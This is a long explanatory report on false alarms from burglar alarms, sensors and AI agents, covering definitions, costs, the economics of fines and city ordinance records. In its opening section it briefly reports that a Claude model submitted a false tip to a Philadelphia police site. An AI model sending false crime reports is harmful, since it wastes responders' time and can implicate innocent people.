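# Who pays for false alarms raised by automated monitors and AI agents

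## What a false alarm is and who can end up paying for it

For police and fire services, a false alarm is an alert that brings or requests a response when no emergency of the kind reported took place. Many come from automated monitors, which are devices or programs that watch for an event and send an alert without a person deciding to. Examples include burglar alarms, smoke detectors and, more recently, gunshot sensors and crash-detecting phones. AI systems have also begun to send reports. Fortune reported in October 2026 that one of Anthropic's Claude models had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders.

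Depending on local rules, the burden of a false alarm can fall on taxpayers, the device's owner, a company in between, or a stranger whose own emergency call has to wait. Who bears it may also affect how willing responders are to act on the next alert.

### From sensor to patrol car

The chain from alarm to responder is best documented for burglar alarms. When a door contact or motion detector trips, the control panel signals a private monitoring company, which may be several states away. An operator there phones the premises and, if nobody answers or the person who answers gives the wrong code, asks the 911 centre (999 in Britain) for police. Staff at the centre give the request a priority and pass it to a responder, the public service that acts on the alert. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that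 each such call in the United States takes about 11 minutes of a dispatcher's time and then, usually, 20 minutes from two officers.

An alert can stop at any step in the chain. The False Alarm Reduction Association, whose members run alarm programmes for public agencies across North America, publishes a template that cities can adapt into law. Its *Model Alarm Ordinance* (2024) places a person at a monitoring company between the sensor and the 911 centre. If the company cannot reach the user on one number, it must try another before it requests police, a procedure the industry calls enhanced call verification. For the first seven days after installation, it may not request police for an ordinary burglar signal unless a person, audio or video confirms a crime. The template also outlaws automatic voice dialers, which phone the emergency services with a recorded message.

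Newer monitors can report a problem without a person. A phone that detects a crash can call for help itself. An AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, such as filling in a form or sending a message, can also write the allegation.

An AI-generated incident report is a report of a suspected crime, danger or fault that an AI system writes or sends, even if a person reads the draft and sends it. AI safety researchers often use "incident report" to mean a report about an AI system's own failure, but this section does not use the term that way. A burglar alarm signal gives only an address and a sensor zone, whereas a report written by an AI system can name a person and describe an act that nobody saw.

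### False, unconfirmed, cancelled, malicious

If officers respond to an alarm and find nothing, they may not be able to tell whether it was false. A cat on the stairs leaves no broken lock, but neither does a burglar who tried the handle, heard the siren and ran. When responders find no evidence either way, the alert is unconfirmed.

Local rules define false alarms in incompatible ways. For the False Alarm Reduction Association, an alarm is false when the responding officer "finds no evidence" of an offence, an attempted offence or a fire, so every unconfirmed alarm counts as false. The City of Raleigh's *False Alarm* page defines an alarm as false when evidence indicates that nobody committed or attempted a crime. Read literally, that requires positive evidence that there was no crime, though officers may not hold to it in practice. The template in ICMA's *alarm ordinance*, from an association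 of city and county managers, defines a false alarm by its cause, which can be mechanical failure, bad installation or the user's negligence. Under one city code on the legal site eCode360, an alarm can count as false only if police responded within thirty minutes, so a slower response keeps it off the user's record.

The thirty-minute rule makes some sense, because an alarm that works well may scare the burglar away and leave officers nothing to find. Blackstone and colleagues cite research that attributes 74.3 percent of incomplete burglaries to the sound of the siren. Published false-alarm rates are based on what police concluded at the scene, so they must include some interrupted burglaries. The number is unknown, but it would have to be very large to change the conclusion that most alarms are false. If 98 percent of a city's alarms are recorded as false and one in ten of those was really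 an interrupted burglary, about 88 percent of all alarms were still false.

A call is cancelled when the monitoring company withdraws its request, typically because it has reached the owner. Under the model ordinance, no false alarm is recorded if the cancellation comes before responders arrive. The False Alarm Reduction Association's *Guide to Alarm Ordinances* (2024) also offers cities an earlier cut-off, the moment of dispatch. The choice affects comparisons between cities, because a city that moves its cut-off from dispatch to arrival will record fewer false alarms even if its sensors misfire just as often. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Summary of Responses to False Burglar Alarms* notes that accepting cancellations gives dispatchers more incoming calls to handle.

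Deliberate hoaxes are a small share of fire false alarms. Crews in England attended 169,717 false alarms from apparatus, 75,941 from people who called in good faith, and 5,821 malicious ones, about 2 percent of the total, according to *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026). In *Fire Loss Report*, Ahrens and Evarts (2020) put malicious calls at 5 percent of US false alarms in 2019, system malfunctions at 31 percent and unintentional calls at half.

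These two breakdowns use different categories. The English "apparatus" group includes alarms that people set off by accident, while the American breakdown separates accidents from malfunctions. England also counts good-faith calls as false alarms, but the American fire service lists "good intent" calls separately.

Much of the argument over fines, gunshot sensors and software-written tips is about which of these events are counted. A committee of the International Association of Chiefs of Police is considering updates to the model ordinance (Bosch, 2026, *SIAC Brings Alarm Industry Perspective to IACP Policy Discussions*), so the definitions may change again.

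### Why a good sensor still produces mostly false alarms

However a false alarm is defined, the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the real event is among all the occasions when the monitor could sound. An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect is.

Suppose 10,000 premises average one break-in a night between them. Their alarms catch 95 percent of break-ins and misfire at 0.1 percent of premises a night. Each night, on average, there are 0.95 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so roughly 9 percent of alarms are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*m*), where *b* is the chance of a break-in at a particular premises on a given night, *h* is the share of break-ins the alarm catches and *m* is the chance of a misfire.

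| Illustration | Break-ins a night | Misfire rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 10 | about 9% |
| Sensor misfires ten times less | 1 | 0.01% | 0.95 | 1 | about 49% |
| Break-ins ten times rarer | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.095 | 10 | about 1% |
| Both changes | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.095 | 1 | about 9% |

Even if the sensor misfired a tenth as often, police would still get slightly more false alarms than real ones, and a tenfold fall in burglary would cancel the improvement. Catching every break-in instead of 95 percent would barely change the share of alarms that are false, which depends mainly on the ratio between the break-in rate and the misfire rate.

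Owners and police also have very different experiences of the same alarms. In the starting case, each alarm misfires about once in a thousand nights, or less than once in two and a half years, and a household might reasonably call that reliable. But the police department that answers all 10,000 alarms finds ten false alarms for every real one.

Burglar alarms also tend to be installed where the base rate of burglary is low. *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for police departments from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, says that burglaries concentrate in and around low-income areas, while alarms are more common in affluent ones.

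Responders learn these odds from experience. Blackstone and colleagues report that police in most communities give burglar alarms a low priority. Phil Schaenman, who wrote a report on the problem for the Urban Institute, a Washington research group, told the Associated Press (2014), "If they cry wolf 98 percent of the time, it's not taken seriously." Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect: people respond less, or more slowly, to a warning source because its past warnings were false. The low priority may also be a sensible response to the odds, with police trusting alarms no less than the false alarm rate justifies.

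### How many, and at what cost

The usual American figures are old. Blackstone and colleagues estimated that 94 to 99 percent of police alarm responses were to false alarms, and put the annual cost to police at $1.8 billion in the early 2000s, the equivalent of 35,000 officers. That cost is based on about 36 million alarm activations that police responded to in 2002, most of them burglar alarms, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Urban Institute data gave a similar false share of 90 to 99 percent, according to Governing's *Police Verify Dangers First to Reduce False Alarms*.

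Articles still cite the 36 million and $1.8 billion figures as if they were current, as CentralSquare, which sells software to public safety agencies, has pointed out. Newer figures are hard to produce because the raw data mostly do not exist. When Blackstone's team asked police departments across North America for their records, they found that few keep alarm-response figures for long, and there is no equivalent of the FBI's crime statistics for alarm responses.

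The 2002 figures work out to $50 per response, but by 2016 estimates had risen to between $75 and $160, before billing and court costs. At those rates, 36 million responses would cost between $2.7 billion and $5.8 billion, but nobody knows whether the number of responses has risen or fallen since.

Fire services keep better records. False alarms made up 8.0 percent of US fire department responses in 2024, against 3.7 percent for actual fires, according to the U.S. Fire Administration. The agency's *About NFIRS* page gives a total of over 33.3 million responses from participating departments, so about 2.7 million were false alarms. The true number is higher because reporting is voluntary. In England, fire false alarms were 39 percent of all incidents crews attended in the year to September 2025. There were 255,047 in the year to March 2026, according to News on the Block's *Over 56,000 emergency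 callouts for false alarms in purpose-built flats*. The US and English percentages are not directly comparable, because American fire departments also run ambulance and rescue calls, which were 65 percent of their work.

### The possible payers

Taxpayers pay by default for the call-takers, dispatchers, patrol time, backup crews and invoicing staff that false alarms require. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing found that fines do not recover these costs in the vast majority of jurisdictions. When it published its guide, roughly one US home in five had an alarm, so households without one were covering much of the cost for those with one.

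Alarm users, the households and businesses whose premises the alarm protects, pay fees and fines and also have extra work to do. Under the model ordinance, they must have someone with access to the site arrive within 45 minutes of a call from police or fire crews. After two false alarms in a year, they must have a licensed company inspect the system.

Monitoring companies and installers can pay in the user's place. The model ordinance provides for fines on a monitoring company that fails to verify a signal and on an installer whose employee sets off the alarm while working on site. In both cases, the false alarm does not count against the user. The association's guide advises cities to fine the party whose behaviour they want to change, even if fining someone else would be easier.

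The model ordinance sets no fines for manufacturers. It affects them only indirectly, by requiring installers to use control panels that meet CP-01, an industry standard for reducing false alarms. Such ordinances usually don't cover shops that sell alarm kits without visiting the customer's premises, either.

False alarms harm some people who are never billed for them. While two officers check a locked shop, other 911 callers wait longer. Over time, a department that assigns officers by call volume may also send more of them to a district with many alarms than to one with many burglaries. Officers also wrongly confront people at the scene, perhaps a cleaner, a neighbour with a spare key, or someone walking past. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's list of typical costs includes the callers who wait but not the people confronted.

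### The instruments

Cities have a fairly small set of tools for moving the cost around:

- Permit: the user registers the alarm with the city, usually for a fee.
- Free allowance: the first few false alarms in a set period cost the user nothing.
- Escalating fine: the charge rises with each further false alarm in the period.
- Suspended response: after a set number of false alarms, police stop attending ordinary burglar alarms at that address until the user fixes the problem.
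- Verified response: responders attend only if a person, a camera or other evidence confirms the alarm, the rule that Salt Lake City adopted in 2000.
- Subscription paid by the city: the city pays a vendor a regular fee for alerts, as many do for gunshot sensors.

An allowance of free alarms that resets each calendar year can weaken fines. If the allowance is two, a user can have two false alarms in December and two more in January and owe nothing, according to the association's guide. A permit can matter far more than its fee suggests, because police may not respond to an alarm without a valid one, as in the burglary in CBS News' *Expired alarm permit leads to no police response during Sacramento restaurant burglary* (2026). Suspension of police response exists partly because some users budget for the fines and don't fix the faulty system. Hold-up and panic alarms, which a person triggers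 by hand, are generally exempt from suspension.

Unlike the rest, the subscription doesn't require anyone to pay extra when an alert turns out to be false. The city has already bought it, and unless the contract provides otherwise, the vendor earns the same whether the alert is true or false.

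## What economic theory predicts when false alarms are charged for

Fines, permits and verification rules change what it costs to send an alert. Blackstone and colleagues argue that the alarm's owner should bear that cost. Their argument depends on what kind of service police provide when they answer an alarm.

### Is answering an alarm a public service?

Economists call a good public when one person's use doesn't reduce the amount left for others and the supplier cannot exclude anyone. In *Public Provision of a Private Good*, Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2018) trace the first condition to Paul Samuelson and the second to Richard Musgrave. They add James Buchanan's point that most public goods are local and get crowded.

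Suppose a shop's alarm leads police to catch a burglar. The shop's owner benefits, but so does everyone the burglar would have robbed next, and police cannot restrict that benefit to people who paid. Answering a real alarm is therefore a local public good, so it makes sense to fund it from taxes.

Blackstone and colleagues treat the response to a false alarm as a private service. If an employee sets off the alarm by mistyping the code, only the owner benefits from the visit. They compare this to a car that breaks down in its owner's driveway, which is not the city's responsibility.

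Nobody knows whether an alarm is false until an officer arrives and looks around. Nearly all the alarms police respond to are false, so taxpayers, most of whom have no alarm, are mostly paying for a private service to alarm owners. The paper proposes verified response, in which private firms compete to make the first visit at the owner's expense. The first visit would also be cheaper, because private guards earn about 47 percent of what police officers do.

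The public benefit of answering real alarms may be smaller than this argument suggests. The paper cites a study of California cities in which 16,000 alarm responses led to 8 arrests. If 1 to 6 percent of those alarms were real, as is typical, police made arrests at no more than 5 percent of the real ones. The paper attributes this to the low priority that police give to alarms. Before the rules changed in Salt Lake City, police took 40 minutes on average to arrive, and most burglars would have left by then.

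Alarms can also deter burglars, but much of that benefit may go to the owner. The 2018 paper contrasts alarms with LoJack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so the tracker protects other people's cars too, and economists estimated that owners received only 10 percent of the benefit. A house with an alarm usually has a sign outside, so a burglar can see it and go next door. The evidence on whether burglars do this is mixed. A study in Newark found no sign that they moved to other targets, but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says burglars mostly avoid alarmed premises because easier targets are available.

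Responses to false alarms may also have some public value, because a patrol car outside a shop is visible to any burglar nearby, whatever set off the alarm. Blackstone and colleagues accept this only if police answer every alarm fast enough for burglars to notice. They add that burglaries in Salt Lake City fell after police stopped answering unverified alarms.

Data from Dallas suggest that patrol cars deter crime. *Police presence, rapid response rates, and crime prevention* used data on the exact location of the city's patrol cars throughout 2009. Officers often left their assigned beat to answer calls elsewhere, which reduced police presence on the beat for reasons largely unrelated to crime there. A 10 percent fall in presence led to a 7 percent rise in crime.

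An officer at a false alarm may therefore deter a burglar nearby, but the beat the officer left loses that protection. Since alarms are more common in affluent areas and burglaries in poorer ones, this shift probably does more harm than good. The Dallas result also undermines the claim that answering false alarms takes nothing away from policing because officers would otherwise just be driving around.

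Police often have some idea in advance of how likely an alarm is to be real. In 2012 British police chiefs said that forces would respond only to confirmed alarms, and a second sensor going off inside the premises could count as confirmation. Uncertainty also doesn't settle who should pay. The 2018 paper compares responding to alarms with subsidising university places, which governments fund without knowing which students will go on to benefit everyone else. Either subsidy can make sense if the odds and the benefit are high enough, so it helps to ask how likely an alarm must be to be real before it is worth attending.

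### How large should the fine be?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a police response costs $100 and attending a real burglary is worth $5,000 to the public, including the owner. If *q* is the chance that an alarm is real, attending is worthwhile when 5,000*q* > 100, or when *q* is above 2 percent.

The sender (the owner or a monitoring company acting for the owner) faces different stakes. Suppose it gains $500 from a response to a real burglary and pays a fine *F* for a false alarm. If *q* is the probability that the alarm is real, the sender reports only if 500*q* > *F*(1 − *q*), or equivalently *q* > *F*/(500 + *F*).

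With no fine, the sender reports everything, including alarms that are almost certainly false. With a fine of $100, the full cost of the response, the sender reports only when *q* is above about 17 percent. This discourages some reports that would benefit the public. If an alarm has a 10 percent chance of being real, responding is worth $400 to the public on average (0.1 × $5,000 − $100), but reporting it would cost the sender $40 on average.

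A fine of about $10 would make the sender's threshold match the public's 2 percent. The fine is far below the cost of the response because the sender gets only a tenth of the benefit when the alarm is real. If the sender received the full $5,000, the fine would have to be about $102.

A $10 fine gives the owner too little reason to prevent false alarms, though. Each one prevented by fixing a sensor or training staff saves the public $100 but saves the owner only $10. A full-cost fine of $100 would correct that, but it would also discourage the owner from reporting uncertain alarms that are worth reporting. A city could in principle keep the $100 fine and pay the owner $4,400 for each alarm that proves real, which would bring the threshold back to 2 percent, but few councils would vote for that.

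The conflict mostly disappears if the sender can check an alarm cheaply before reporting it. Suppose looking at a camera costs $5 and always shows whether the alarm is real. Checking is better for the sender than reporting without a check if 5 < *F*(1 − *q*), and better than staying silent if 500*q* > 5. With no fine, the sender never checks. With a $100 fine, it checks any alarm with a 1 to 95 percent chance of being real. In that range, the public also prefers a $5 check to a $100 response that may be wasted.

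| Rule | Silent when *q* is | Checks first when *q* is | Reports unchecked when *q* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | never | never | any value |
| $10 fine, no check possible | below 2% | n/a | above 2% |
| $100 fine, no check possible | below 17% | n/a | above 17% |
| $100 fine, $5 check | below 1% | 1% to 95% | above 95% |
| $100 fine, $35 check | below 7% | 7% to 65% | above 65% |

The $35 in the last row is what private firms in Salt Lake City usually charge to send a guard, according to Blackstone and colleagues. An owner who paid that for each visit would ignore any alarm with less than a 7 percent chance of being real, although the public would want a guard to check any alarm with more than a 0.7 percent chance. If 1 to 6 percent of alarms are real, the owner would ignore most of them.

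In practice, checks also make mistakes. Suppose the $5 check wrongly dismisses one real burglary in ten, and an alarm has a 20 percent chance of being real. The public would do slightly better if the sender skipped the check (an average of $900, against $877 with the check), but the sender does much better by checking ($85 against $20) because it bears little of the loss from a missed burglary.

### Penalties for silence

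Banks must report suspicious transactions and many professionals must report suspected child abuse, usually with a penalty for silence and none for a mistaken report. In the example, a penalty *S* for failing to report a real event lowers the sender's threshold to *F*/(500 + *S* + *F*). With a $100 fine for false reports, a $4,400 penalty for silence makes the sender's threshold match the public's 2 percent. With no fine for false reports, the threshold is zero whatever the penalty.

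If filing a report takes some effort and brings the sender no benefit, the sender reports a possible problem when the probability that it is real exceeds the cost of filing divided by the penalty for silence. A sender that spends $50 on each report and risks a $2,500 penalty reports anything with more than a 2 percent chance of being real. If the penalty rises to $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

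*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens to the value of the reports. A bank handles a transfer that may be money laundering. It can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it a signal that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to pay the cost of filing a report. Government investigators see only whether the bank filed, because a short form cannot carry everything the bank knows, and they choose how hard to investigate. If they prove laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine. Reporting an innocent customer costs the bank nothing beyond the filing.

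What the bank does depends on the size of the fine:

- If the fine is low, it neither monitors nor reports, and accepts that it will sometimes pay.
- In a middle range, it monitors and reports only the transfers that look suspicious.
- If the fine is high, it monitors and reports every transfer, because even one that looks innocent has a small chance of being laundering.

(There is also a gap between the low and middle ranges where the model has no equilibrium in which both sides stick to a single course of action.)

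Suppose one transfer in ten is laundering and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. If the bank reports only suspicious transfers, half of its reports are correct. If it reports everything, one in ten is correct, so investigators might as well pick transfers at random. In Takáts's formulas, selective reporting produces about 4.5 times as many prosecutions as reporting everything, which produces exactly as many as reporting nothing. Reporting everything also wastes the bank's money on monitoring and filing, so the public is worse off than with no fine. This differs from the cry-wolf effect in psychology because the investigators are perfectly rational and reports on every transfer contain no information.

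One conclusion is that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, investigators also look harder at unreported transfers, so a bank that fails to report one is more likely to be caught, and the same fine gives it a stronger incentive to report.

Takáts also recommends charging banks for each report, because sometimes no fine works. If filing is cheap enough compared with monitoring, any fine large enough to make a bank monitor also makes it report everything. With the numbers above, this happens once monitoring costs more than about seven times as much as filing. A reporting fee fixes the problem by making filing more expensive. It also makes each bank take into account that its reports dilute everyone else's. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, though some banks would still gain at the expense of others.

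Unlike a false-alarm fine, the fee applies to both true and false reports. In the alarm example, a $10 fee per report would also give a threshold of 2 percent. Takáts adds that higher fees may be needed because technology is likely to make reporting cheaper. An automated monitor already sends reports at almost no cost.

The model fits American figures from 1996 to 2004, when fines and bank reports rose while prosecutions fell after 1999, but other things could have caused that pattern. The result also depends on reports containing very little detail. If a bank could credibly tell investigators how suspicious each transfer looked, investigators could rank the reports even if the bank reported everything.

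### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

The fine could fall on someone other than the alarm's owner. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in a survey of the economics of liability, describe Guido Calabresi's principle of the cheapest cost avoider, which covers accidents that any one of several people could have prevented. If bargaining were free, those people would agree that whoever could prevent the accident at the lowest cost should do so. Bargaining is usually too expensive, so Calabresi proposed that the law should make that person liable. In the case of false alarms, a 911 caller waiting for police can't negotiate with every alarm owner in the city.

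The cheapest avoider of a false alarm depends on its cause. One British study attributed about half of alarm activations to user error, such as wrong codes and open windows, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The user can prevent those most cheaply. But another British study, cited by Blackstone and colleagues, found that insects triggered 30 percent of alarms and pets 10 percent. For those, better sensors or installation might be the cheapest remedy.

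The monitoring company can often check an alarm most easily, because it already handles every signal before police do. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms* reports that requiring companies to try two phone numbers cut false alarm calls to police by around 25 to 40 percent. But some companies don't comply, because they fear liability if they fail to call police about a real burglary. Like Takáts's bank, they can be penalized for not reporting but often not for false alarms. A fine for each false alarm would give them a reason to check. Sandy Springs, Georgia, is one city that has fined alarm companies. Fining companies would also be easier to administer, since a city would deal with a few companies instead of thousands of owners.

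Manufacturers can prevent errors in every device at once. Suppose a better sensor adds $2 to the price and prevents one false alarm for every 20 devices sold. If each police response costs $100, the sensor saves the public $5 per device. Buyers won't pay the extra $2 if police respond for free, and Blackstone and colleagues suggest that free response has discouraged both owners and manufacturers from improving alarms. Fining users could indirectly give manufacturers a reason to improve them, but only if buyers can tell which alarms misfire less. But manufacturers can do little about an employee who forgets the code, so making them pay for every false alarm would be a poor choice.

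The effect of a charge also depends on whether the payer is liable for every false alarm or only for careless ones. Under a negligence rule, a company that makes the required calls pays nothing for the false alarms that remain. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that this can encourage too much of an activity. In their example, an activity is worth $100 to the person doing it, costs $80 to do carefully and still causes $30 of harm. The activity produces a net loss of $10, but the person gains $20 and carries on. Similarly, an alarm company that pays only for skipped calls has no reason to stop selling alarms where burglary is very rare. Negligence is also hard to prove, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says police cannot verify that companies made both calls.

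Strict liability, which means paying for every false alarm, avoids both problems, but a victim has no reason to take care if someone else pays all the costs of an accident. A police department that recovered the full cost of every wasted trip would have less reason to screen calls itself. Departments are unlikely to recover that much in practice, because fine collection rates can be as low as 60 percent. At that rate, a $100 fine works more like a $60 one. The standard correction divides the penalty by the share actually paid, which would raise the fine to about $167.

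### Why few cities adopt these rules

Only 33 North American communities had adopted verified response by 2016, although Blackstone and colleagues believe it is efficient. They explain the low adoption with public choice theory, which assumes that voters, officials and companies pursue their own interests in politics much as they do in markets. A policy that gives most people a small gain can fail if a few people lose a lot, because the losers have more reason to organise.

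Under Salt Lake City's old rules, an owner got four free false alarms a year and paid $100 for each one after that. Police put the cost of a response at $60. Owners therefore received a subsidy until their tenth false alarm in a year, and the average owner had fewer than one. The paper estimates that verified response left the average alarm owner $103.24 a year worse off and the average alarm company $5,411 worse off, while everyone else gained $9.08 each.

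Few people will go to a council meeting over $9.08. The Utah Alarm Association bought a full-page newspaper advertisement against the change, and alarm companies in Southern California jointly hired lobbyists to keep police responding to all alarms. The industry generally supports escalating fines, which mostly affect a few repeat offenders such as banks and jewellers, whose insurers require them to have alarms. In most of the communities that adopted verified response, the police chief made the decision, which avoided a council vote but let the next chief reverse it.

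The paper's estimates don't show that the gains outweigh the losses. If 13 of every 100 households set off false alarms, the most the paper assumes, the other 87 gain about $790 between them and the 13 lose about $1,342. The rule is worthwhile only if its other effects, such as faster responses to other calls, are worth at least $5.50 a year to each household, and more once the alarm companies' losses are counted. That is a small amount if response times really improve.

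It's also unclear how much the companies lose. The paper found that new alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62 percent, but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says local alarm companies reported similar sales and higher revenue. Some cities may also have good reasons to refuse. Residents may prefer police officers to private guards, and a senior police official in Broomfield, Colorado, told the researchers that the city had enough officers to answer alarms when they weren't busy.

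### What the real numbers might be

Researchers have measured few of the quantities that matter in the model. Blackstone and colleagues collected estimates of the cost of a response that run from $36 in 2003 to $160 in 2016, but these leave out the cost to the caller who waits. The average monitoring fee is about $35 a month, but it also buys deterrence, peace of mind and insurance discounts, so it doesn't show how much an owner values a police visit.

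The value to the public of attending a real burglary is the hardest to estimate. In 2000, Salt Lake City police answered 9,439 alarms, of which 64 were valid. At $60 a response, they spent about $8,850 for every valid alarm. That was a good use of money only if attending a real burglary was worth more than $8,850, and Blackstone and colleagues do not estimate that value.

The fine that gives the sender the right threshold depends heavily on the value of attending a real burglary. If that value were $1,000 instead of the $5,000 in the example, the fine would be about $56. If it were $50,000, the fine would be about $1.

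## The record of alarm fines, on users and on alarm companies

Cities that charge for false alarms usually bill the alarm user, but a few have billed the monitoring company instead. The fullest record of billing companies comes from Sandy Springs, Georgia, a city of about 105,000 people near Atlanta.

### How a typical ordinance works

Besides the False Alarm Reduction Association's template, cities can use one that police organisations wrote with the alarm industry. The Security Industry Alarm Coalition (SIAC), a trade body, promotes it, and *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Model Alarm Ordinance* (Kuhns, 2022) reprints its 2020 version.

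Under that template, a household pays $25 for a permit and must renew it every year. The first false alarm in a permit year costs nothing and the second costs $50. The fine rises by $50 each time, up to $250 for the sixth, and is $500 for each of the next three. A user with nine false alarms in a year would owe $2,250 in fines. After the tenth, police answer only verified alarms from that address, and the user has to install video, audio or similar equipment.

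A user has 30 days to appeal in writing. A hearing officer decides whether the false alarm more likely than not took place, and can reduce or cancel the fine even if it did. The user can also take a class on avoiding false alarms instead of paying one fine of up to $100. If the user simply doesn't pay within 30 days, police stop responding to alarm signals from the address until the user pays.

Many cities hire a private company to keep the permit records and send the bills. Murchison (2021) reported that users in Roswell, Georgia, pay $25 a year, part of which goes to the company that manages the false alarm programme. Sandy Springs went further and let its administrator, CryWolf Services, decide by itself whether a call counted as false.

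Some cities have recently moved away from free allowances and charges that rise with repeat false alarms. Ann Arbor, Michigan, bills a flat amount per false alarm, $160 from July 2026 and $190 from July 2027, according to the City of Ann Arbor's *Alarm Fees*. Halifax, Nova Scotia, recorded about 5,200 false alarms in 2025. Since 1 September 2026 it has charged $50 for every false alarm at a house and $300 for every one at a business or apartment building, according to haligonia.ca's *No more warnings*. Reading, Pennsylvania, approved a flat $500 fee after firefighters answered about 300 needless alarms in three months, according to FireRescue1's *Pa. city approves $500 fee for false fire alarms* (2026).

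A flat fee makes most sense if many users each cause a few false alarms. But in Iron Mountain, Michigan, one hotel caused 24 of the fire department's 55 false alarms in 2025, according to The Daily News' *IM looks to charge for too many false alarms* (2026). Officials want to charge businesses only for repeated false alarms, so the hotel would pay and almost everyone else would not. All of these changes are too recent to have results.

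### What happened when cities fined users

The older programmes do have results, though nobody compared these cities with similar ones that left their rules alone.

| Place | Charge on users | False alarms afterwards | Other changes at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County, Maryland | Fines after a free allowance | About 60% fewer | Registration; stricter checks by monitoring companies |
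| Seattle | Similar to Montgomery County | About 60% fewer | Similar to Montgomery County |
| Little Rock, Arkansas, 2006 | Top fine raised from $96 to $200, after three free | 66% fewer in seven months | Registration; two verification calls; discount for cancelling |
| Memphis, 2017 | $140 after two free | 20% fewer | None reported |
| Sandy Springs, 2012 to 2017 | Escalating fines | About 17% fewer over five years | None reported |
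| Irvine, California, 1999 | $50 to $100 for the fourth, then more | No change within days | Permits; tracking software |

Alarm calls fell most where monitoring companies also had to check alarms, or the city encouraged them to. Where a city relied on the fine alone, calls fell by about a fifth or less. That fits the earlier finding that two verification calls cut alarm calls by 25 to 40 percent on their own, but six places are too few to be confident about the pattern.

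In *Opportunities for Police Cost Savings Without Sacrificing Service Quality*, Schaenman, Horvath and Hatry (2012) estimate that alarm programmes saved police about $6 million a year in Montgomery County and at least $1.7 million in Seattle. They describe the programmes' common feature as a shift of the burden from police to alarm companies and their customers, so they do not credit the savings to fines alone.

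Little Rock police answered 3,718 false burglar alarms from January to July 2006, 7,343 fewer than a year earlier, according to Security Sales & Integration's *New Alarm Ordinance Reduces Number of False Alarms and Ensuing Revenues*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette put the saving at about $705,000, based on the city's estimate of $96 per response. Using the Justice Department's older estimate of $42, the saving would be $308,000.

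Memphis police answered nearly 62,500 alarm calls in 2016, of which 458 were valid. The city spent more than $1.7 million on them, or about $27 each, according to Security Sales & Integration's *False Alarm Fine Increase Led to Reduction in Dispatches, Memphis Police Say*. After the fine rose to $140, about five times that cost, false alarms fell by only 20 percent. One reason may be that every user gets two free false alarms a year, so the higher fine doesn't affect a household that has only one or two.

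Irvine's result is the weakest evidence in the table. The Los Angeles Times found no change, but the ordinance had been in force for only a few days, too short a time for any user to use up three free alarms and receive a bill. The city had 13,000 to 14,000 false alarms a year and 65 to 70 real burglaries or robberies.

Sandy Springs began fining users in 2012. False alarms fell from about 12,000 a year to about 10,000 by 2017, according to Rough Draft Atlanta's *Brookhaven and Sandy Springs false alarm fines could be wiped out* (2021). City officials said most of the drop came early, and the decline then stopped. SIAC, by contrast, says fining users under its template cuts dispatches by 60 percent on average.

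### The study the industry points to

Kuhns, a criminologist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, wrote his 2022 study for SIAC through his own consulting company. SIAC helped choose the four police agencies, partly for their reputation for managing alarms well. Kuhns handled the data without SIAC's involvement and discloses most of the study's limits.

He had hoped to compare the five years before each ordinance with the five years after, but could not get any data from before, and the study has no control group. It therefore cannot show whether false alarms fell because of the ordinances, and it cannot support SIAC's 60 percent figure. He also could not assess the financial effect, because some of the private companies that run these programmes would not release complete data, particularly on money.

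It does show that the share of permit holders with no false alarms rose in all four places. But that share can also rise because a city registers thousands of owners whose alarms rarely misfire, even if the old offenders have as many false alarms as before. Multiplying the remaining share by the number of permits gives a rough count of users who had at least one false alarm.

| Agency (ordinance since) | Period | Permits | Share with no false alarms | Users with at least one |
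|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte (1996) | 2011–2020 | 264,597 to 363,640 | 92.9% to 96.6% | about 18,800 to 12,400 |
| Montgomery County (1996), homes only | 2011–2020 | 74,755 to 92,000 | 85.8% to 91.0% | about 10,600 to 8,300 |
| Marietta, Georgia (2007) | 2011–2020 | 3,624 to 10,402 | 70.5% to 88.9% | about 1,070 to 1,150 |
| Atlanta (2013) | 2013–2020 | 24,914 to 106,848 | 68% to 89% | about 8,000 to 11,800 |

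By this measure, Charlotte and Montgomery County improved, Marietta stayed about level and Atlanta got worse. Atlanta's share improved because it had four times as many permits, and Kuhns himself notes that its alarm dispatches grew. The gains in Charlotte and Montgomery County are more impressive, but both ordinances were already 15 years old when the data begin, so better equipment could explain the gains as easily as fines.

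One of the figures also looks wrong. Kuhns reports that Marietta averaged about 25 alarm dispatches a year, but also that 8.7 percent of its systems each caused three or more a year. Even with the 2011 number of permits, those systems alone would cause more than 900 dispatches a year.

The study found that, on average, fewer than 1 percent of Charlotte's alarm systems caused three or more dispatches in a year. Charlotte waives the first two fines, so it fines almost no users, although the few it does fine may account for a lot of police time.

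### When users don't pay

Police departments mostly enforce fines by not responding to alarms from users who haven't paid. In August 2015, burglars set off the alarm at a convenience store in Spokane, Washington, at about 5:30 a.m. The monitoring company, ADT, called police, who ignored the call because the owner had not paid a fine and late fees for a false alarm in March. The burglars spent an estimated 30 minutes taking lottery tickets and cash, and officers arrived after 2 p.m., according to Security Sales & Integration's *Unpaid False Alarm Fines Result in Delayed Police Dispatch*.

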